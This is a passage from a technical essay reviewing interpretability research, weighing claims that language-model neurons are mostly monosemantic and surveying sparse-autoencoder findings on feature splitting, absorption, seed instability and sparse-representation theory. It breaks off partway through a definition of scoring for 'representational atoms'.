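His most striking case comes from a frontier language model. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both results contained "pr". A reader who knew neither Base64 nor Bengali could not have seen the connection.

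Cammarata concludes that when people call a neuron polysemantic, they often just haven't found a good explanation for it yet. He lists five possible reasons a neuron can seem polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations, a network that learned poorly, recursive generalization and superposition. The list is sensible, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever a neuron seems to have unrelated meanings, he can reply that someone will find the relation later, as he did with "pr". People are also good at finding relations after the fact, such as heat for "socks" and "volcanoes".

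A blind test could deal with this. Analysts would write down the two main meanings of 100 neurons that seem to have two. An experimenter would mix these with 100 pairs of meanings taken at random from different neurons, and judges would try to pick out the real pairs. If neurons branch into related meanings, the judges should do well. If the grouping is arbitrary, they should be right about half the time, or less often, since superposition works best for meanings that rarely occur together.

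### Why 1.7 percent and 90 percent are not like for like

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on his sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In the audit, as thezvi quotes it, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

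It is tempting to put the 90 percent next to the 1.7 percent from 2023 and conclude that neurons have become fifty times easier to understand. As thezvi points out, the two figures aren't an apples-to-apples comparison. Almost everything about the measurement changed between them:

| | OpenAI's survey, 2023 | GPT-2 XL sample, 2026 | Qwen3-32B audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
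| Who interpreted them | GPT-4 | Cammarata with modern AI tools | Researchers with modern AI tools |
| What counted as success | Predictions correlate above 0.7 with the activations | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Result | 1.7 percent | About 70 percent | About 90 percent |

The most important change is in what counts as success. The 2023 survey measured how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activity on each token, while the later audits checked whether a neuron has one main meaning. The "iy" neuron could easily pass the audits but fail the survey, because an explanation that mentioned only "iy" would miss every "do it yourself". A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might pass the survey if its explanation named both, and still fail the audits because it has two meanings.

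The audit also raises the figure by counting each neuron's two poles separately. A neuron that responds to legal Latin in one direction and to cake recipes in the other would count as two clean poles, but a count of whole neurons would class it as polysemantic. Even setting such cases aside, if 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles.

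Both GPT-2 XL figures describe the same model, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools and a different criterion. Separating the two effects would require applying one criterion in both cases. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error around 70 percent of about four percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't measure whether another judge would have agreed about the same neurons.

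### Replies from other researchers

Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, argues more broadly that networks use one learning principle rather than two, so researchers can study neurons as they are. He says that with modern tools this goes better than most people expect, and that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand by limiting what they can be doing, as in a crossword. He also suggests, calling the idea highly speculative, that this may be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term.

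Most of the early enthusiasm was about the last step. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

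Potts's remark is fair about the speculative last step but less fair about the InceptionV1 comparison, which other people can repeat. It was also fair about language models in October, because Cammarata had published examples and preliminary estimates without the tests an outsider would need to check them.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are fractions of different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone can know that a neuron responds to bargains that turn out better than the expensive alternative (an example from the essay) without knowing how its 15,360 weights produce that response or what later layers do with it. Hilton's figure is presumably a rough way of expressing how much of this knowledge is still missing, and it is compatible with most neurons having a good one-line label.

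Nanda's worry about completeness applies to the audit even if its figures are correct. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent that are not understood amount to between 65,000 and 131,000. These numbers don't include the offshoots of the poles that count as understood. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users can't assume that such a mechanism would be among the poles with good labels.

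Cammarata's best answer to this worry is the crossword comparison. He argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as deception, because the explained parts narrow down the possible explanations for the rest. This might work, but a crossword has a setter who makes the answers fit together, and nobody has done that for a language model. A wrong label that looks right will also mislead people about the neurons around it. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

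Leo Gao, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 survey, seems to have been lukewarm about the essay, though this is secondhand. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who described his social media feed as half OpenAI staff from outside interpretability celebrating the essay and half interpretability researchers, including Gao, saying it was fine. thezvi himself thinks the work changes what people should believe about how models are organised, but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, told Head Topics that the findings had not been peer reviewed.

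Goodfire also has a financial interest in these claims, because it sells interpretability and benefits if people believe that networks are easy to read. IBTimes UK puts its February 2026 valuation at $1.25 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This isn't evidence that the claims are false, but it is a good reason to want other people to test them.

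### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it on 23 November 2026, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and also when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look like a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, but in both cases it helps the model produce the same name. An automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John.

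In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This helps Cammarata's side and comes from people outside Goodfire, but it is a different claim from his. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so some consistency in its output is guaranteed. Shone and Dunlap found that this vector seldom stands for two unrelated things in one context. But "John" can mean the hacker's tool or the evangelist, and a person trying to infer from the neuron's activity which subject the model is representing would still need to know which of them is present.

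### What blind tests of labels would add

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, sort the computations that activate a neuron into "modes" and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. Their case no longer depends on whether a neuron seems to have one meaning. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A list of top examples would miss this second mode, and the neuron shows why "mostly one" is a useful category.

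They also evaluate their descriptions in four ways, which test different kinds of knowledge:

- Detection tests whether a description can separate inputs that activate the neuron from inputs that don't.
- Mode classification tests whether it can tell which of the neuron's modes an input belongs to.
- Simulation tests whether it can predict the activations themselves, as OpenAI's 2023 score did.
- Input synthesis tests whether someone can use it to write new inputs that activate the neuron.

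Simulation is the closest to the 2023 survey, so it offers the best chance of a fair comparison. Running it on GPT-2 XL with new descriptions but the survey's passages and 0.7 threshold would show how much of the rise from 1.7 percent came from better descriptions.

Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This comparison matters because a capable language model may be able to write a plausible description of almost anything. If its descriptions predicted the activations of random directions equally well, good scores for neurons would show only that the model was good at writing descriptions. If neurons score clearly better, their axes are special in the way a basic unit must be.

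For these tests to be convincing, the people who write the labels need to fix them before seeing the test inputs. The inputs should include weak activations and near misses as well as the strongest examples, and the judges shouldn't know whether they are scoring a neuron or a random direction. Two teams could also label the same neurons separately and count how many meanings each neuron has. If one team finds that 90 percent have a single meaning and the other finds 60 percent, the difference would measure how loose the definition is and so quantify Nanda's objection.

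Researchers have also tested neurons in practical use, with mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on their top passages, their automated descriptions and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without any training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, so the descriptions must have contained information about when the neurons are active. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

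## Features learned by sparse autoencoders, and why they are not a settled list

For about three years before the return to neurons in 2026, much of the field had set them aside. Researchers who expected superposition looked instead for a list of more directions than there are neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

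### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built squeeze many features into a few numbers, and an SAE attempts the reverse. It starts from an activation vector h with n numbers, such as the residual stream at one token, and calculates a strength for each of m latents, which are the entries in its dictionary. It then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

f = σ(Eh + b)

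h′ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Column i of the matrix D is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ is how strongly that latent is active.

Because m is usually several times larger than n, many combinations of latents could rebuild the same vector. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring most of the strengths to be zero. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, σ is the ReLU, every direction has length 1, and training minimises

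L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over a large collection of activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and raising λ leaves fewer latents active at the cost of a larger error. Nothing in the formula rewards a latent for being intelligible. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be readable ones.

The penalty has a side effect. Suppose only one latent is active, its direction is exactly right, and its true strength is a. Training then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best value is f = a − λ/2. Every such latent comes out too weak by λ/2, and one whose true strength is below λ/2 disappears. Two later activation rules avoid this:

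- TopK keeps the K largest strengths for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A variant called BatchTopK applies the quota to a whole batch of vectors, which lets complicated tokens use more latents than simple ones.
- JumpReLU leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the threshold for each latent separately and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

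A researcher can choose the sparsity level of a TopK SAE directly but, as Leask and colleagues point out, has to train several JumpReLU SAEs with different penalties to reach a particular level.

The researcher also picks the size of the dictionary. A larger one reconstructs the activations better but takes more work to interpret and more compute to train. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, so an SAE with 49,152 latents needs about 75 million weights to describe a single layer of a model that has 124 million in total.

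Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model whose neurons each represented a single feature by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to split its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. The squared error used to train an SAE doesn't create the same incentive.

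Other algorithms can search for sparse descriptions more thoroughly than an SAE does. Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the model.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

Bricken and colleagues first applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, including one that responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T. DNA makes up only a small fraction of the examples that activate the neuron most correlated with that latent. A dictionary for a second model contained a latent whose activity had a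 correlation of 0.92 with that of the DNA latent.

To check whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers rated a sample of neurons and latents without knowing which was which. He judged how well an explanation fitted at every level of activation, because looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This was the strongest evidence at the time for abandoning neurons as the basic unit, although a network with only 512 neurons is especially likely to use each one for several features.

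When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it normally gets from its MLP block. With their largest dictionary and a weaker sparsity penalty, it kept 94.5 percent. They left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method also works on a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Other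 latents seemed to represent deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the existence of these latents, because a model can represent lying without itself producing lies.

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is few enough for a person to look through. But the reconstructions didn't capture everything. They accounted for "at least 65%" of the variance in the activations. The rest could include features the dictionary lacks, small errors in the ones it has, or structure that no list of directions describes well. About 65 percent of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were inactive across a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were active.

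### What a larger dictionary adds

Dictionaries of different sizes contain different latents, even for the same layer of the same model. In the one-layer transformer, the dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64-encoded data. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. Distinguishing letters from digits can help the model predict the next token, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

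Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries are summaries of that set. If so, the number of latents in a dictionary wouldn't matter much, because an analyst could start with a small dictionary and use a larger one where more detail was needed. Leask and colleagues tested the idea with two procedures.

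The first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar latent in the next smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel, and adding it to the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually made the reconstruction worse because the same information was then counted twice, so the latent had to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

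The dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the dictionary with 768 latents have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. This suggests the smaller dictionary had lost information that the larger one kept, rather than just describing "make sure" in vaguer terms. By the 0.7 rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. The error was still falling at the largest size tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so these experiments don't show a size at which the list is complete.

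A larger dictionary can also be worse because combining things that belong apart can lower the sparsity penalty. For example, a network might represent colour and shape in directions at right angles to each other. With separate latents for "blue" and "square", a blue square activates both with strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent can point along the diagonal between the two directions and activate with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Under TopK, the combined latent frees one of the K places. Three colours and three shapes need six separate latents or nine combined ones, and a large dictionary has room for the nine. This is how an SAE ends up with the equivalent of Peng and colleagues' "sidewalktree".

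To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in the first one's dictionary instead of on activation vectors. It learns to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic directions, called meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns were meaningful, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had it pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

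This is good evidence that many latents can be divided, but not that meta-latents are the basic units. The meta-SAE accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the latent directions, and some of the remaining 45 percent may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Because a meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, meta-latents could themselves be combinations of something simpler. The latent for the Android operating system, for instance, broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last of these looks like a mixture itself.

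### The same data with a different seed

Even SAEs with the same dictionary size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

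Since latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

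Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a test where 1 is perfect. The latent it was paired with in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have known about the first latent. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, although one would expect them to overlap more if SAEs were converging on a true list.

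More recent work suggests that some latents are much more reproducible than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often a direction similar to each latent's appeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 percent. This isn't comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because the dictionaries were half the size and the match depended only on decoder directions. About half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

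Removing stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. The two groups also respond to different patterns in text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

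Individual unstable latents rarely reappear across runs, but together they occupy roughly the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the runs find the same subspace but describe it with different directions. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel are enough to describe every point in it, so if several features lie in one plane, little determines which directions an SAE learns. They demonstrated this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of 100 features pointed in unrestricted directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that real unstable latents arise in the same way. If they do, the subspace may be a better unit in those cases than any direction in it.

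How stable the latents are also depends on the activation rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer:

| Activation rule | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

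The original ReLU method is the most consistent of the three but the least accurate. Longer training makes TopK more consistent only up to a point, and about 8 percent of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Other groups have tried to make SAEs more consistent by anchoring the directions to examples in the data, by training on text that the model generated itself, or by imposing an order on the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. They caution that this took several complete training runs, and that no single training objective yet gives the same result. Pooling also preserves any tendency that all the runs share. If the penalty is lower for one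 "blue square" latent than for separate "blue" and "square" latents, that is true for every seed, so the pooled dictionary will keep the combined latent.

### Latents with holes in them

A latent can have a clear meaning and still be inactive on some inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one cause, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", both should be active. The SAE can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the L direction to the direction of the "lion" latent and leaving the general latent inactive. The reconstruction is as good as before, with one active latent instead of two. The general latent now covers words that begin with L, except "lion" and any other word whose latent has absorbed the L direction.

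First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. The experiments used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *A is for Absorption* first looked for splitting by applying sparse probing to latents instead of neurons. For the letter L, a probe with two latents did much better than a probe with one, so the SAE had spread the letter over at least two latents. For N, the second latent made little difference. Chanin and others then took the main latents for each letter and measured how often those latents failed on words that other latents had absorbed. These failures were more frequent in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

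An auditor who uses a latent to detect harmful requests wants it to respond to all of them. The auditor can't check this by reading the passages that activate the latent, because those passages don't include the requests it misses. The usual tests of a latent's label can't settle it either, because the random passages they use as inactive examples contain few harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore measured what they call sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't cause a low score.

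In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most latents scored well. But of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. Unsuitable passages from GPT-4.1-mini could explain these failures, so human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They rated 79 percent of the 62 indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83 percent of real activating passages mixed in as a control.

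Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. This decline also occurred in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent the problems of large dictionaries. These averages cover only fairly common latents with simple triggers, because Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or often failed to respond to shortened versions of its own examples. In the million-latent dictionaries, this removed 79 percent of the sampled latents.

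### Good scores on an untrained network

If an SAE's latents show what a language model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should look much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude.

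A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated that latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the trained and random networks scored about equally well at every layer tested. The reconstruction measures were also often similar. The scores were still meaningful, because the descriptions did hardly better than chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

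A random network can get such scores because it still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can assign a latent to a single word, and "the word 'nature'" then accurately describes when that latent is active. The score measures how well the description fits, so it can't show whether training had anything to do with the latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, from the first layer to the last. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

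Bricken and colleagues ran an early version of this control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many latents that responded to single words and others that they couldn't interpret sensibly, and concluded that training had produced a richer structure than the text alone. The two results are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. In addition, a person who reads through the latents will notice that they all respond to single words, which an average score doesn't show.

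Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, hardly any latents reappeared reliably across seeds, though many of their descriptions still scored highly. A study that reports how readable its latents are would be much more convincing if it also reported how many reappear with another seed and how a random network scores on the same test.

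### When a simple probe is enough

Someone who already knows what to look for, such as harmful requests, can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe directly on the activations instead of using an SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two approaches at detecting harmful requests in 2025. Simple probes did better than detectors built from SAE latents, and the team moved some of its effort away from SAEs.

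A probe would be expected to detect harmful requests better than a detector built on SAE latents. The probe can use any direction in the activation vector, and training chooses the one that best separates the labelled examples. The latents contain only what the encoder kept, and an SAE that explains 65 or even 90 percent of the variance has lost some of the information. The SAE's training also gave no special weight to harmful requests, so absorption may have scattered the concept over many latents.

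The comparison is a fair test of SAEs as detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether latents are basic units. A probe's direction isn't a basic unit either, since it may combine several features that happen to occur with harmful requests in the training examples, such as rude language and the names of chemicals. Like the sparse probes for neurons, this kind of probe finds only properties that someone thought to test.

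### Useful without being the true list

Defenders of SAEs now emphasise their use for discovery. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives a clear example from the same image network that contains the cat-and-car neuron. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but no neuron covered some of the orientations in between. Gorton trained an SAE on the layer containing these neurons and found latents for several of the missing orientations. Gorton then confirmed what the latents responded to by testing them on drawings of curves with known orientations and radii. This check doesn't depend on the SAE being complete, or on another seed producing the same dictionary.

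The same network had neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. When Gorton used an SAE to decompose one of these neurons, it produced a latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a higher sparsity penalty λ, the mixed latent weakened and the two single-orientation latents grew stronger. This suggests that the mixed latent was a fault of the SAE, as Gorton suspected. It also shows how much the result depends on λ, since a researcher who expects single-orientation latents can raise λ until they appear. Ruling that out would require a reason to prefer the higher λ that doesn't depend on how the latents look.

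Tian and colleagues mention other uses of this kind, including exploring a model's training data and generating hypotheses about other collections of text. In such work, a missing latent means one fewer idea, and a misleading one takes time to test and reject. Someone who needs a complete list, for example to rule out hidden deception, can't tolerate either error. Paulo and Belrose make the same distinction when they call an SAE's output a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

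Leask and colleagues recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. An analyst who wants to know whether a model distinguishes individual chemical elements needs a large dictionary, because Anthropic found latents for particular elements only in its larger ones. For an overview of the subjects a layer represents, a dictionary with a few hundred latents may be easier to use, even though it omits specific details such as the phrase "make sure".

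## A formal definition of a basic unit, and how neurons and features score on it

Choosing a dictionary to suit the task doesn't settle whether a layer has basic units of its own. Hu and colleagues think it does, and in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* they define such units mathematically and score neurons and SAE latents against the definition. The scores depend on how much directions in activation space overlap, and a network's behaviour doesn't determine those overlaps.

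### Angles that behaviour does not fix

Suppose a layer produces the activation vector h, and the rest of the network computes its output f(h) from it. Now multiply h by an invertible matrix A, and have the next step undo this before it does anything else:

h′ = Ah

f′(h′) = f(A⁻¹h′) = f(h)

The altered network gives the same output on every input, but its activations have a different geometry. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If A doubles the first coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and are about 53° apart. Someone who knew only the networks' outputs couldn't tell which angle was the real one.

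In a transformer, the matrices that read from the residual stream can absorb A⁻¹, and those that write to it can absorb A. Layer normalisation limits this because it divides by the stream's length, which changes under a stretch but not under a rotation. A stretched network therefore needs an extra step before each normalisation to keep the same behaviour, which slightly changes its architecture.

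Neurons have much less of this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the calculation. With a ReLU, the neighbouring matrices can make up only for reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. An axis can be special to the calculation in this way without having a single meaning. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a measure of overlap there should give the same result whatever A is.

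### When a sparse description is unique

Overlaps matter because of a theorem from signal processing. Take a dictionary of directions with length 1, and let μ be its coherence, the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring the sign. If

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then no vector has two different descriptions that each use at most K of the directions. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the result to work by Donoho and others in 2001 and 2003.

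If a vector had two such descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. We can scale this combination so that its largest strength is 1. Along the direction of the largest term, that term contributes 1, and each of the at most 2K − 1 other terms contributes no more than μ. The others add up to less than 1, so they can't cancel the largest term.

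The pentagon in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues has a coherence of 0.809, which meets the condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, where the limit is one third. Two active features can in fact be ambiguous here, because directions 1 and 3 add up to a multiple of direction 2. This is why the network output feature 2 when features 1 and 3 were active.

For a realistic case, consider Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents. So many directions can't all be at right angles. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible coherence for m directions in n dimensions:

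μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))) = √(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.019

Even at that minimum, 2K − 1 has to stay below 51.8, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active directions. The guarantee is weaker for ordinary dictionaries. Among the 134 million pairs formed by 16,384 random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12, which reduces the guarantee to four active directions. A single pair of near duplicates with an overlap of 0.9 reduces it to one active direction.

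A dictionary that fails the test may still give unique descriptions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact limit depends on the dictionary's spark, which *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) defines as the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero. A description that uses fewer than half that many directions is unique. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 2,305, so descriptions that use up to 1,152 of them are unique, whereas the coherence test guarantees uniqueness only up to four.

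Researchers use coherence anyway because the spark is difficult to evaluate (Shen, Yu and colleagues, *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*, 2021). According to *Uniqueness Conditions for A Class of l0-Minimization Problems* (2013), the coherence condition can be very restrictive. *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) constructs a worst case, a dictionary whose spark is as low as a known bound for its type allows. The spark also applies only to exact descriptions. An SAE's reconstruction is approximate, so two quite different descriptions might come equally close to the same activation. Low coherence helps here too, because it limits how far noise can move the solution.

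The theorem takes the dictionary as given. It doesn't rule out a second dictionary, learned from another random seed, that describes the same activations just as sparsely with other directions. For basic units to be unique, both the dictionary and the sparse description of the activations in it must be unique.

### What counts as an atom

Hu and colleagues call their basic units representational atoms. A list of directions D = (d₁, d₂, …) is a set of atoms for a collection of activations if it meets two conditions. Every activation must be a sum of at most K of the directions, each multiplied by a strength, and no two directions may overlap by more than a small number ε. They measure overlap with what they call the atomic inner product:

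⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ

The matrix in the middle cancels the effect of A. In the stretched example, DDᵀ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an overlap of 4/8 − 1/2 = 0, as they did before the stretch.

To show that this is the right geometry for language models, they compared the activations of 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities. The ordinary angles between activations centred well away from 90°, because the activations tend to point in a shared direction, but the angles under the new measure centred close to 90°. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the way the group estimated the middle matrix for this test would put typical angles near 90° for almost any network. They inverted the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 Wikipedia activations k, which makes the data's spread equal in every direction.

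A candidate list gets two scores:

- Fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the activations that the list can reconstruct.
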